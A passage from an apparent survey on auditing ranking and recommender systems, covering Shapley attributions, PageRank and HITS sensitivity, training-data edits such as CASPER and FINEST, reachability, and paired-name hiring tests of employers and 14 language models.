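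The remedy is to scramble attributes in combination, then divide the total effect between them. Datta and colleagues do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns together. ShaRP adapts their approach to rankings. Let R(S) be an item's average rank when the auditor replaces its values on a set of attributes S with those of randomly chosen other items, and leaves its remaining values alone. The contribution of attribute i to the item's rank is:

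φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ R(S and i) − R(S) ]

Here d is the number of attributes, |S| is the number of attributes in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. If the attributes are scrambled one after another, φ(i) is the number of places the item loses when i is scrambled, averaged over all possible orders. The contributions of all the attributes add up to the difference between the average rank and the item's actual rank.

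Pliatsika and colleagues explain why Texas A&M ranks 34th of 189 departments in CSRankings, about 61 places above the middle. They attribute 20.8 of those places to systems research, 19.5 to artificial intelligence, 18.7 to interdisciplinary research and 2.0 to theory. When they explain the department's score instead of its rank, interdisciplinary research comes first, systems drops to third, and theory counts against the department. The two explanations differ because a few departments with very high scores raise the average, leaving over 70 per cent of departments below it. Texas A&M's theory output can therefore be below average but still better than that of most departments.

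Systems research also dominates among the top departments, which an earlier version of the paper calls contrary to expectation. This is less surprising given the weights in the CSRankings score used in these experiments, which Campbell and Moskovitch list as 12 out of 27 for systems, 7 for interdisciplinary research, 5 for artificial intelligence and 3 for theory. Artificial intelligence contributes more than interdisciplinary research to Texas A&M's rank despite its smaller weight, which is a more informative result.

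Pliatsika and colleagues also suggest that Texas A&M should prioritize systems research to improve its rank. That doesn't follow from the contributions, which compare the department's existing output with that of a randomly chosen department. The effect of one more paper on its rank depends on the scores of the departments just above it. An attribute can therefore explain most of an item's position even if increasing it further would do little to raise the item's rank.

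Scrambling can also reveal whether a learned ranking model uses a protected attribute. Pliatsika and colleagues trained two models on data recording the sex, race and weight-lifting ability of applicants to a moving company. One model made almost no use of sex, but race raised applicants by roughly 400 places across most of the ranking of the 2,000 people in the test set. The other model used both, and they often mattered more than lifting ability in the lower half of its ranking. Altering the data to make the rankings fairer reduced these effects but did not remove them.

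If an applicant's rank moves when the auditor changes a trait that should not matter, such as sex, that is much closer to evidence of bias than an unstable order is. But this test can miss the effect of proxies. If the company deleted the column for sex, the measured influence of sex would fall to zero, even if weight-lifting ability still acted as a proxy for it.

Computation time also limits the method, because the number of combinations doubles with every added attribute. On census data with ten attributes and about 3,500 people, the exact calculation took more than half an hour per person. Comparing each person with 20 others instead of all of them, and reusing stored results, cut the time to under ten seconds with almost no loss of accuracy.

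### How PageRank and HITS respond to changed links

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, solves this equation:

r = cAr + (1 − c)t

The list r holds every page's score. The matrix A records the links and divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. The list t gives each of the n pages the same starting share, 1/n, and c is usually 0.85. At that value, a page's score is the share of time a person would spend on it if they followed a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

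Suppose there are three pages. X links to Y and Z, Y links to Z, and Z links to X. The table shows what happens if Y adds a link to X.

| Page | PageRank before | PageRank after |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.388 (2nd) | 0.433 (1st) |
| Y | 0.215 (3rd) | 0.234 (3rd) |
| Z | 0.397 (1st) | 0.333 (2nd) |

X overtakes Z. Y's score also rises, although no page has added a link to it, because X now has a higher score to pass on. In a larger network, such effects can spread through many pages, so it is hard to predict from the links alone which pages will gain or lose.

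PageRank does put a limit on the total disturbance. Suppose someone rewrites all the links on a set of pages whose combined score is p. Those pages pass on a share c of their score, so redirecting it can take at most cp from some pages and give cp to others, a first change of 2cp in total. Each later step passes on a share c of the change before it. Adding up the steps gives:

total change in scores ≤ 2cp ÷ (1 − c)

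At c = 0.85, this limit is about 11.3p. Pages with very low scores therefore can't change the network's overall scores much, however they rearrange their links. The limit doesn't directly constrain ranks, so a tiny change can still swap two nearly tied pages, just as a tiny change in the weights swaps two nearly tied job candidates.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg's HITS gives each page two scores. A good authority is a page that good hubs link to, and a good hub is a page that links to good authorities:

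authority of v = sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to v

hub score of v = sum of the authority scores of the pages v links to

Every score starts at 1. The algorithm applies the two rules in turn, rescaling the numbers as it goes, until the proportions settle.

HITS has no random jump, so a small change can have an extreme effect. Suppose ten pages link only to P, eleven other pages link only to Q, and there are no other links. After one round, P has an authority of 10 and Q has 11. After two rounds they have 100 and 121, and after three they have 1,000 and 1,331. As the rounds continue, P's share of the total shrinks toward zero. If two of the pages that link to Q disappear, P grows faster and Q's share shrinks toward zero instead. Under PageRank, the same change would only move Q from a narrow first place to a close second.

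Xie, Ma and colleagues, in *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics*, cite a 2001 study in which Ng, Zheng and Jordan analysed the stability of both algorithms using matrix perturbation theory and linked random walks. In matrix terms, the growth factors 10 and 11 are eigenvalues. HITS is fragile when its two largest eigenvalues are close together, because a few changed links can then determine which group of pages gets all the authority. An auditor can check how close they are before removing anything.

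### Finding the influential links and pages

Kang and colleagues call their search for influential links and pages the PageRank auditing problem. The auditor chooses a function L that summarises the list of scores in one number. The influence of a link from page j to page i is the rate at which L changes as the link gets slightly stronger or weaker:

influence of the link from j to i = ∂L(r) / ∂A(i, j)

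The algorithm looks for the k links, pages or groups of pages with the greatest combined influence. Checking every possible set of k would take too long, so it picks the most influential element, removes it, recalculates and repeats. Kang and colleagues prove that the chosen set has at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the influence of the best possible set. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

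Differentiating the PageRank equation shows that a link's influence is proportional to the score of the page it comes from. This helps explain why, as Kang and colleagues noticed, influential pages usually rank high. But a derivative describes only the effect of weakening a link slightly, and deleting a whole page can have a quite different effect.

Xie and colleagues delete the page. Their software removes one node from the graph with all its links, reruns the ranking algorithm, and adds up how many places every remaining node has moved:

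sensitivity index of v = sum over all other nodes u of | position of u before − position of u after |

The method then restores the node and moves on to the next. It also adds up rises and falls separately for each group of nodes, such as men and women, so an analyst can look for removals that help one group and harm another. It works for any graph ranking but is slow. A Facebook network of 734 people and 74,254 links took about 25 minutes, and Xie and colleagues used reduced versions of their other two datasets to keep the computation manageable.

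The index has a flaw that inflates it most for high-ranking nodes. The published algorithm compares positions in the old list with positions in the new one, which is one entry shorter, so every node below the deleted one moves up a place even if nothing else changes. When Xie and colleagues removed the discussion forum of the Calgary Flames, an ice hockey team, from a network of 464 Reddit communities, 395 communities rose and 31 fell. The forum had ranked 22nd, so the shorter list alone would have moved 442 communities up one place. Users of the index should correct for this by deleting the node from the old list and renumbering that list before the comparison.

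Some results are too large for the flaw to explain. The forum of a rival team, the Colorado Avalanche, fell 81 places when the Calgary Flames forum disappeared. In the Facebook network, the person with the fourth-highest index ranked only 312th, so high rank can't account for that person's influence.

### One blog and the liberal share of the top 100

In one case, Xie and colleagues used HITS to rank 397 American political blogs, connected by 12,365 links, from before the 2004 presidential election. They then simulated someone trying to tilt the ranking without being noticed. They excluded any removal that would lower the rank of one of the top five blogs, and sorted the remaining removals by sensitivity index.

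The second blog on the list was liberaloasis.com, a liberal blog outside the top ten. Deleting it changed the positions of 368 blogs, of which 232 rose by up to 16 places and 136 fell by up to 30. Most of the movement was between about 50th and 150th place, where few readers would notice it. Conservative blogs tended to rise and liberal ones to fall, and the liberal share of the top 100 fell from 82 to 77 per cent.

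HITS always gives the same ranking for the same graph, so the five-point drop isn't noise. The drop is five blogs out of 100, and if liberaloasis.com was in the top 100, one of the five is the blog that Xie and colleagues deleted.

Even if a fair share means a proportional one, the five-point drop could have moved the list towards it or away from it, because Xie and colleagues don't report what share of all 397 blogs were liberal. If it was about 80 per cent, the top 100 was close to proportional both before and after the deletion. If it was 50 per cent, liberal blogs were heavily over-represented and the deletion made the list slightly more balanced.

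Xie and colleagues tried deleting each blog and examined one near the top of the list, so the result is close to a worst case and is weak evidence of what a typical deletion would do. The other deletions could have supplied a baseline, as repeated runs do for a noisy system. If most of them moved the liberal share by a point or less, liberaloasis.com would be an unusual weak spot, but if many moved it by four or five points, the whole ranking would be fragile.

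Such shifts do not necessarily show favouritism. In the Reddit network, deleting the Calgary Flames forum raised the share of sports communities in PageRank's top 50 from 48 per cent to 52 per cent, although the forum was itself about sport. The size and direction of the shift depend on which nodes the deleted node linked to and on those ranked just outside the cut-off.

The blog case does show that the ranking depends on a single node. If one blogger had closed a site, or one host had quietly hidden it, different political views could have filled the middle of the list. That is a weakness in a news ranking, whichever side gains. To test for bias, an auditor could pair liberal and conservative blogs with similar numbers of links and similar ranks, delete each in turn, and compare the effects. If deleting the liberal blogs consistently moved the list further, the ranking would depend more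 on individual liberal blogs than on comparable conservative ones. Even then, the cause might be how bloggers link to one another, since HITS doesn't use a blog's politics as an input.

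## Editing the training data and retraining

A recommender system learns from all its users' records, so one person's mistaken click can change what another user sees after the next training run. Researchers test for this by editing a public dataset and retraining their own copy of a model.

### What one edited record does

Oh and colleagues call their version of this test rank list sensitivity. They train a model on the first 90 per cent of each user's history and have it rank every item at each point in the remaining 10 per cent. They then delete one interaction, such as a song play, from the training data and retrain the model from the same starting values with the same random seed. The result is the average similarity between the old and new rankings, over all test points and several repetitions with different seeds. They also try inserting an interaction or replacing the item in an existing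 one.

Each pair of runs shares a seed, so two runs on unedited data would give identical models, and any difference between the lists comes from the edit. This doesn't show how much the edit matters in practice. Betello and colleagues found that a new seed alone can replace most of a top-20 list, so a company that retrains with a new seed each time may already be changing its lists as much as any single edit would.

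The experiments cover four models that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. LSTM, JODIE and LatentCross are recurrent networks, which process a user's history one item at a time. YouTube has used LatentCross. TiSASRec instead weighs all the recent items together and accounts for the time between them. The four datasets record song plays on LastFM, check-ins on Foursquare, edits to Wikipedia pages and posts on Reddit. They range in size from about 134,000 interactions to 1.3 million.

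Deleting one random interaction usually gave an average RBO between 0.75 and 0.95, and occasionally one below 0.6. Oh and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for two shuffled lists, which fits a version of RBO that counts every depth equally. On that scale, LatentCross's 0.93 on Foursquare is 87 per cent of the way from random to identical. The first ten places hardly affect such a score, but the Jaccard similarity of the top-ten lists also fell.

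Accuracy barely moved. Across the four models, mean reciprocal rank changed by at most 0.0009 and recall at 10 by at most 0.0032.

Oh and colleagues give two reasons why editing one record in a million can change a model's rankings. First, a model trains on small batches of records and adjusts its parameters after each batch. An edited record alters one adjustment, so every later batch starts from a slightly different model, and the difference grows over repeated passes through the data. Second, training optimizes only how highly the model ranks the user's actual next choice, so it does not constrain the order of the other items.

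### How CASPER chooses a record

If differences grow from batch to batch, editing an early record should change the recommendations more than editing a late one. Oh and colleagues tested this with LatentCross on Foursquare, where the model trains on records in time order. The RBO was 0.961 after deleting a random user's last check-in and 0.856 after deleting a random user's first check-in.

Their search method, CASPER, uses this to look for the most disruptive record without retraining the model for every candidate, which on Foursquare would take more than 170,000 training runs. It has four steps:

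1. Make a graph with one node for each training interaction.
2. Draw an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next interaction, and another to the next interaction that anyone has with the same item.
3. Count the later interactions that each one leads to, directly or through others. Only interactions with no incoming arrow need a count, because an interaction always leads to more records than its successors do.
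4. Edit the interaction with the highest count, then retrain once.

The table applies this to six check-ins, in time order.

| Record | Check-in | Arrows to | Later records it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, café | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Ben, museum | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Ann, museum | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Cal, museum | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | Ben, park | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | Cal, park | none | 0 |

CASPER would edit record 2, Ben's museum visit. That visit leads to Ann's and Cal's visits to the same museum, and then to Cal's visit to the park. Ann's café visit came earlier but leads to fewer records, because nobody else went to the café.

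The method needs the training data and the length of the model's input history, but not the model's parameters. The next table gives its results on Foursquare, measured by RBO.

| Model | Delete a random record | Delete CASPER's record | Replace the item in CASPER's record with the least popular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| TiSASRec | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| JODIE | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.523 |
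| LatentCross | 0.934 | 0.666 | 0.519 |

LatentCross looked the most stable of the four models under random deletion, so an auditor who tried only random edits would have recommended it, but it was the least stable under CASPER's deletions. After the replacement, its lists were about as similar as shuffled lists.

Which record the auditor picks hardly matters for LSTM. LSTM and TiSASRec use only a user's latest 50 interactions, which Oh and colleagues say limits how far a change can spread. But LSTM's recommendation lists change a lot even after a random deletion, so its training may amplify any disturbance, as it would a change of random seed.

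CASPER doesn't always find the worst record. When the recommender was JODIE, a method adapted from earlier research on attacks lowered RBO to 0.719 with one deletion. CASPER also relies on training in time order, so its count could point to the wrong record in a system that shuffles its data first.

### Finding weak spots from the recommendations

Shriver, Elbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recommender System Stability with Influence-Guided Fuzzing*, start from a system's recommendations instead of the order of its training data. Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it random or unexpected inputs. Their dataset, MovieLens-100K, has 943 users and 1,682 films, so there are about 8 million ways to add one rating. Each retraining took more than two minutes, so trying every addition would have taken about 30 years.

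To narrow the search, the method estimates which users, films, genres or rating levels have the most influence. A user counts as influential, for example, if many other people's lists contain films that this user has rated. The method then adds, removes or changes ratings involving the most or least influential groups and retrains the recommender. It measures the effect as the share of users whose former top film has dropped out of their top ten.

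The most dramatic result is for FunkSVD, a system that describes each user and film with a short list of learned numbers. Adding ten ratings displaced the top film for 44 per cent of users. That figure is more informative than the multiple Shriver and colleagues report, which is over 40,000 times the effect of ten random ratings. The multiple is close to meaningless because, in 100 trials, the random ratings affected only one user once, an average of 0.0011 per cent of users.

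The ten ratings went to films whose average was close to 5, the top of the scale. A film usually keeps an average that high only while few people have rated it, so one mediocre rating can lower it sharply. FunkSVD was probably putting a few obscure films at the top of many lists. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by giving less credit to films with few ratings.

When the auditor doesn't know what kind of algorithm is running, Shriver and colleagues suggest rotating through several ways of adding ratings. With 100 ratings added this way, 77 per cent of FunkSVD users lost their top film, against 5 per cent with random additions. But the rotation did worse than random additions on Item-Item, a system that recommends films similar to those a user liked, where 0.9 per cent of users lost their top film, against 2.7 per cent. Item-Item was more sensitive to a different edit. Changing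 100 of the most influential user's ratings to the lowest value altered its lists 13 times as much as changing 100 random ratings. An auditor who finds little effect may therefore have tried the wrong kind of edit.

Noise may explain some of these numbers too. In LightFM, the fourth system, the top film changed for 1.15 per cent of users with ten random ratings and for 1.09 per cent with 100. If the ratings were responsible, 100 of them should have affected more users than ten, so most of these changes probably come from retraining itself.

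### Users whose lists change most

Oh and colleagues also divided users into fifths by how accurately the model predicted their choices. The fifth with the least accurate predictions had the least stable top-ten lists, whichever method was used to choose the record to delete. In a later paper, *FINEST*, Oh and colleagues found the same pattern in another model, BERT4Rec. The relative gap in stability between the fifths with the most and least accurate predictions was 143 per cent.

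This is a fairness question because the people who already get the worst recommendations also get the most arbitrary ones. Akpinar and colleagues argue that when an unrelated user's data changes someone's recommendations, the change follows no consistent criteria. They connect this problem to leave-one-out unfairness, Black and Fredrikson's term for when adding or removing one person's training data changes someone else's outcome. Instability also makes users vulnerable to manipulation, since a small group can change what others see by interacting heavily with some content.

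Whether the gap amounts to bias depends on who the badly served users are. Oh and colleagues write that some demographic groups may suffer more than others, and cite their 2022 experiments. But those experiments grouped people by accuracy, not by age, sex or race. An auditor would have to check whether a protected group is over-represented in the bottom fifth.

The gap may also have a fairly innocent explanation. A model that can barely predict what someone wants will give many items nearly the same score, so a small shift in scores reorders them. In that case, the instability results from poor prediction, and better data about those users might reduce both problems.

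### Whether the reordering matters

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still think they don't matter. On this view, rank list sensitivity measures changes in the order of items that the model was never trained to order, while the model ranks the user's actual next choice about as well as before.

Oh and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies. First, someone may act on a particular recommendation, such as a drug or treatment. If an unrelated edit could easily have changed it, perhaps neither doctor nor patient should follow it. Second, a developer choosing between equally accurate models should choose the more stable one. Third, models with the same accuracy differ in stability, so accuracy alone is an incomplete measure.

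The first point is convincing for medicine, but the experiments used songs, check-ins, page edits and posts, where a different list of equally good suggestions may do no harm. The second needs a qualification, because a system that showed everyone the same ten bestsellers would be extremely stable, and on some datasets it might not be much less accurate. The third shows only that the lists differ, which the sceptic already accepts, and not that anyone is worse off.

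A better reply might consider the effect on the items being ranked. A musician whose song drops from third place to fortieth in thousands of lists loses listeners, even if every one of those users finds an equally good song, and accuracy scores don't measure that loss. But the objection still applies to scores that weight all positions equally. Hardly anyone sees the four-thousandth place in a list, so an audit meant to show harm should report what happens near the top.

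### Making lists more stable

*FINEST* is a remedy as well as a test. Oh and colleagues take a trained model and save its lists as a reference. They then train it further for 50 passes, randomly deleting, replacing or inserting about 1 per cent of the interactions in each pass. As well as predicting the next item, the model has to keep its old top-K list in order. If s(k) is its current score for the item that held place k in the reference list, the penalty for breaking the order is:

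penalty = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of max(0, s(k + 1) − s(k) + 0.1) + sum over k from 1 to K of max(0, s(k + K) − s(k) + 0.1)

The first sum is zero only if each item outscores the item previously ranked just below it by at least 0.1. The second sum is zero only if each item outscores the item previously ranked K places below it by the same margin, which keeps items from outside the top K from entering it.

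Oh and colleagues edited 0.1 per cent of the training data in their tests, or about 170 records on Foursquare, so the scores aren't comparable with those for a single record. Under random deletions, TiSASRec's top-ten Jaccard similarity was 0.273, and *FINEST* raised it to 0.651. The top-ten lists from before and after the deletions then shared about eight items, up from four. The improvement was smaller for LSTM under CASPER's deletions, from 0.114 to 0.217, and most of the top ten still changed.

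Accuracy held steady or rose slightly, perhaps because the random edits gave the models more varied training examples. The penalty improved stability more than the edits did. For BERT4Rec on the LastFM data, similarity rose from 0.316 to 0.366 with the edits alone, 0.435 with the penalty alone and 0.476 with both.

But *FINEST* preserves whatever list it starts from. A different seed for the base model would have produced a different reference list, and the method would have preserved that one just as strongly. If the original list ranked women too low, *FINEST* would help keep them there. A developer should therefore test the reference lists for bias before stabilising them.

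Another approach is to allow ties. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* that scores can be stable when the ranking isn't. If two items' shares of a vote change from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51, the scores hardly move but the winner changes. Their "inflated top-k" method normally returns k items, and returns more when the scores around the cut-off are too close to separate. If deleting a single record shifts the list of scores by less than a chosen distance ε, for all but a share δ of the records, the method guarantees that the old and new selections have at least k items in common, for all but the same share of records.

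The guarantee holds for any data and any number of items, and Liang and colleagues prove that no comparable method returns exactly k items more often. The method seems well suited to a shortlist of job applicants, where an employer can interview an eleventh person, but less so to a phone screen with ten slots. It also needs stable scores to start with, which a retrained neural network may not produce. Liang and colleagues suggest averaging models trained on random samples of the data, which would take far more computing time.

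Too much stability is a fault as well, since a recommender should notice when tastes change. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a test of both. They take two years of five-star book ratings from the website Goodreads and give half the books in the second year new identities, so the model has to treat them as new. One model trains on the first year and another on both years. The test then measures how often each places a hidden book in its top 20:

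stability = 1 − (old model's score on year 1 − new model's score on year 1)

plasticity = new model's score on year 2 − old model's score on year 2

| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| UserKNN (finds users with similar histories) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| NeuMF (a neural network) | 1.008 | 0.276 |
| BPRMF (learned numbers for users and books) | 0.989 | 0.283 |

The most stable algorithm adapted least, and Lavoura and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between stability and adaptation. The evidence is weak, because the stability and adaptation rankings of three algorithms would be exactly opposite one time in six by chance. Two of the stability scores are above 1, which means the second year's data improved predictions for the first year. This may be partly because the newer model was trained on what users did later, a leak that the researchers acknowledge and are working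 to remove. The test also measures retained accuracy, so it would miss the kind of reordering that Oh and colleagues found.

### What users can do to their own lists and to other people's

So far the edits have represented accidents or attacks. They can also represent people's choices, and then how much the list changes measures how much control people have. For example, a job seeker who wants to leave sales for nursing should be able to bring nursing posts into their feed by changing their searches and profile. If a qualified person can't get those posts recommended after several changes, the system gives that person too little control. Akpinar and colleagues use a similar case to explain reachability, an idea they credit to earlier work by Dean and colleagues and by Curmei and colleagues.

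Sharma and colleagues define a past and a future version:

past reachability of item j = the highest probability of being shown j now that a user could have had by rating their last k items differently

future reachability of item j = the highest probability of being shown j after k more recommendations that a user can get by choosing how to rate each one

In the past version, the items stay the same and only the ratings change. In the future version, each rating affects what the system shows next, so the user also influences which items they get to rate.

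Instability applies the same idea to other people:

instability of user A with respect to user B = the largest distance between A's recommendations with and without B's changes

B can again change past ratings or choose future ones. The distance ranges from 0, when A's recommendation probabilities don't change, to 1, when none of the items that could have been recommended to A before can be recommended now.

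Both measures are maximums. High reachability means that some set of ratings would bring the item up, but a real user would have to guess which ratings. High instability shows how much a determined adversary could change other users' recommendations, and ordinary users may affect one another far less.

Sharma and colleagues computed the measures on MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They tested matrix factorization, which gives each user and film 100 learned numbers and predicts ratings from them, and a recurrent network that computes those numbers from rating histories. Both reachability and instability rose when users could change five ratings instead of one, and both were higher with matrix factorization than with the recurrent network. The researchers suggest that small changes to a dataset may have little influence on large deep learning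 systems.

That seems to contradict Oh and colleagues, who edited one record and substantially changed the lists that recurrent networks produced. The results probably differ because Sharma and colleagues feed the edited history to the network without retraining it, whereas the instability that Oh and colleagues describe builds up during retraining. Sharma and colleagues' result therefore applies between training runs, and is weak evidence of what happens when a company updates its model.

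The shortcut for matrix factorization is to refit only some of the model's learned numbers: the user's when a user changes their own ratings, and the rated films' when an adversary changes ratings. The published procedure compares recommendations made with the original film numbers to those made with the refitted ones. Refitting could change the recommendations even if the adversary changed nothing, so some of the reported instability may come from the shortcut. A fairer baseline would refit the film numbers once with the original ratings.

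The group comparisons are tentative. The 30 most active users caused an average future instability of 0.30 in other people's recommendations, compared with 0.19 for 30 moderately active users, and the confidence intervals almost overlap. Popular films looked easier to reach than moderately popular ones, but those intervals overlap.

### Randomness and control

Many recommenders choose partly at random so that users see some variety. Sharma and colleagues model this with a parameter β:

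probability of item j = exp(β × predicted rating of j) ÷ sum over all items of exp(β × predicted rating)

At β = 0, every item is equally likely. As β grows, the item with the highest predicted rating takes nearly all the probability.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of randomness. According to its list of contributions, more randomness improves stability and harms reachability, but according to its conclusion, the reverse is true. In the experiments, less randomness led to larger gains in reachability and more stable recommendations, which supports the list on reachability and the conclusion on stability.

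The reachability result depends on a ratio called lift, the probability of seeing an item after the best edit divided by the probability before. At β = 5, some lifts were around 1,000, while at β = 0.8 most were barely above 1 and the largest were around 10. But an item with a large lift may have had almost no chance of being seen before the edit. Suppose 99 out of 100 films have a predicted rating of 4 and the other, film X, has a predicted rating of 3. The table shows the probability of seeing X if the user's edits raise its predicted rating a little or a lot.

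| Predicted rating of X | Probability at β = 0.8 | Probability at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (before any edit) | 0.45% | 0.007% |
| 3.5 | 0.67% (lift 1.5) | 0.08% (lift 12) |
| 5 | 2.2% (lift 4.9) | 60% (lift 8,800) |

If the user can raise X above the other films, less randomness gives them more control. If they can raise it only to 3.5, the lift is still larger at β = 5, but their chance of seeing X is eight times smaller than at β = 0.8. Whether randomness helps depends on how far a user's ratings can move the item, so an audit should report the probabilities along with the lift.

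Stability can't increase with β over the whole range either. Sharma and colleagues tried values of β from 0.2 to 6 and found recommendations more stable at the higher ones. But at β = 0 the system would ignore ratings altogether, so nobody could disturb anyone else's recommendations. Users also couldn't improve their own, so this stability wouldn't help anyone who wanted something different.

### The smallest edit that removes a disparity

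Some audits start from a measured difference between groups and look for the fewest training records whose removal would eliminate it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Recommendation Bias*, by Zafeiriou, Tsaparas and Pitoura, does this for a recommender that works much like PageRank. The recommender takes a random walk between users and the films they rated, often returning to the user who wants a recommendation, and scores each film by how often the walk visits it.

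Their data, from MovieLens-100K, covers 670 men, 273 women, 226 action films and 222 romances. The measure is a preference ratio:

preference ratio = average score for romances ÷ average score for action films

The ratio for men was about 0.70. Zafeiriou and colleagues count any ratio below a chosen target as bias. They set the target at 1 and search for men's ratings of action films to delete. They use a formula to estimate the effect of each deletion without rerunning the whole recommender.

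The first search removes the individual ratings that have the most effect. The second picks certain men and removes all their ratings of action films, and the third picks certain action films and removes all men's ratings of them. Removing individual ratings takes the fewest deletions, but they are spread over 320 men and 148 films. The second search removes ratings from only 44 men, and the third from only 22 films, including *Air Force One*, *The Godfather* and *Independence Day*.

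The search for individual ratings and the search by user choose entirely different men. The first favours men who rated few films. If a man has rated 20, each rating accounts for a twentieth of the walk's steps from him, so deleting one makes a noticeable difference. The search by user favours men with many ratings of action films, because it deletes all of them at once.

The 44 men, or the 22 films, are one sufficient correction among many, so it would be wrong to say that they caused the disparity. A smaller correction may exist, because the searches sort candidates by estimated effect and take the best ones in turn, which is fast but doesn't guarantee the smallest set. Ge and colleagues (2022) instead look for explanations in the features of the items, which might be easier for a developer to act on than a list of users.

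It is also doubtful that "bias" is the right word here. If the men in the data like action films more than romances, a ratio below 1 may be accurate personalisation, and deleting their ratings would make their recommendations worse. Comparing men with women comes closer to measuring fairness, but that gap was small, with men's average score for romances at 92 per cent of women's. The method would be more useful for a disparity already shown to be unjustified, such as well-paid jobs scoring lower for women than for equally qualified men.

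Even then, deleting almost any set of men's ratings of action films would reduce the disparity somewhat, since such deletions generally send more of the walk towards romances. An auditor could delete the same number of these ratings at random and measure how much the ratio changes. If random deletions reduced the disparity nearly as much, it would be spread through the data, and cleaning up a few records would not reliably remove it.

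## Swapping a personal attribute while holding the rest fixed

A paired test needs only black-box access to the model, unlike deleting training records and retraining, which requires a copy of it. Economists have long used paired tests on employers, and auditors of hiring software now use those results as the human baseline. Researchers have since used paired tests to vary the attributes of people who ask for recommendations, where differences are much harder to interpret.

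### Fictitious applicants and real employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered over 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick names far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not to the people they asked. They typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés to each ad, with a Black-sounding name on one of each pair.

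Applicants with White-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black-sounding names got one for about every 15. A White-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. The racial gap was wider among stronger résumés, which raised callbacks by nearly 30 per cent for applicants with White-sounding names but by less for those with Black-sounding names.

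The researchers put names at random on different résumés, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably have noticed. The study therefore wasn't strictly a paired test, but each résumé sometimes carried one kind of name and sometimes the other, so the differences in content average out over thousands of applications.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in the pair and a distinctively White name on the other. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the contact rate for Black applicants.

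Kline and colleagues applied for up to 125 different jobs at each company, so they could also compare companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that reported only the average would have missed both patterns. The gaps varied little with the outside vendor that ran a company's hiring website, so screening software probably doesn't explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

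### Fourteen language models as hiring managers

A language model that keeps no memory of earlier applications can be tested with pairs of résumés that differ only in the attribute being studied. Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study of CVs with swapped names was an early example. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), the language-model software in that study reproduced many of the race and gender disparities known from older hiring algorithms. That finding is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models behave differently.

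Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models from eight developers. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names, which came from the lists in the two field experiments. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to advancing the applicant to a phone screen. They set the temperature to zero so the model always gave its most probable answer.

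To test for gender, they gave each applicant male and female versions of both a White and a Black name, which doubled the number of pairs to 48,048. They report gender results for 13 of the models.

In the table, a positive race gap favours White-coded names and a positive gender gap favours men. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Share of applicants advanced (race test) | Race gap (points) | Pairs where only the White / only the Black name advanced | Gender gap (points) |
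|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
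| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | 871 / 904 | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |

(The models are in order of release. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

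GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-coded names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. No later model significantly favoured White-coded names or men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points, and ten of the 12 with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

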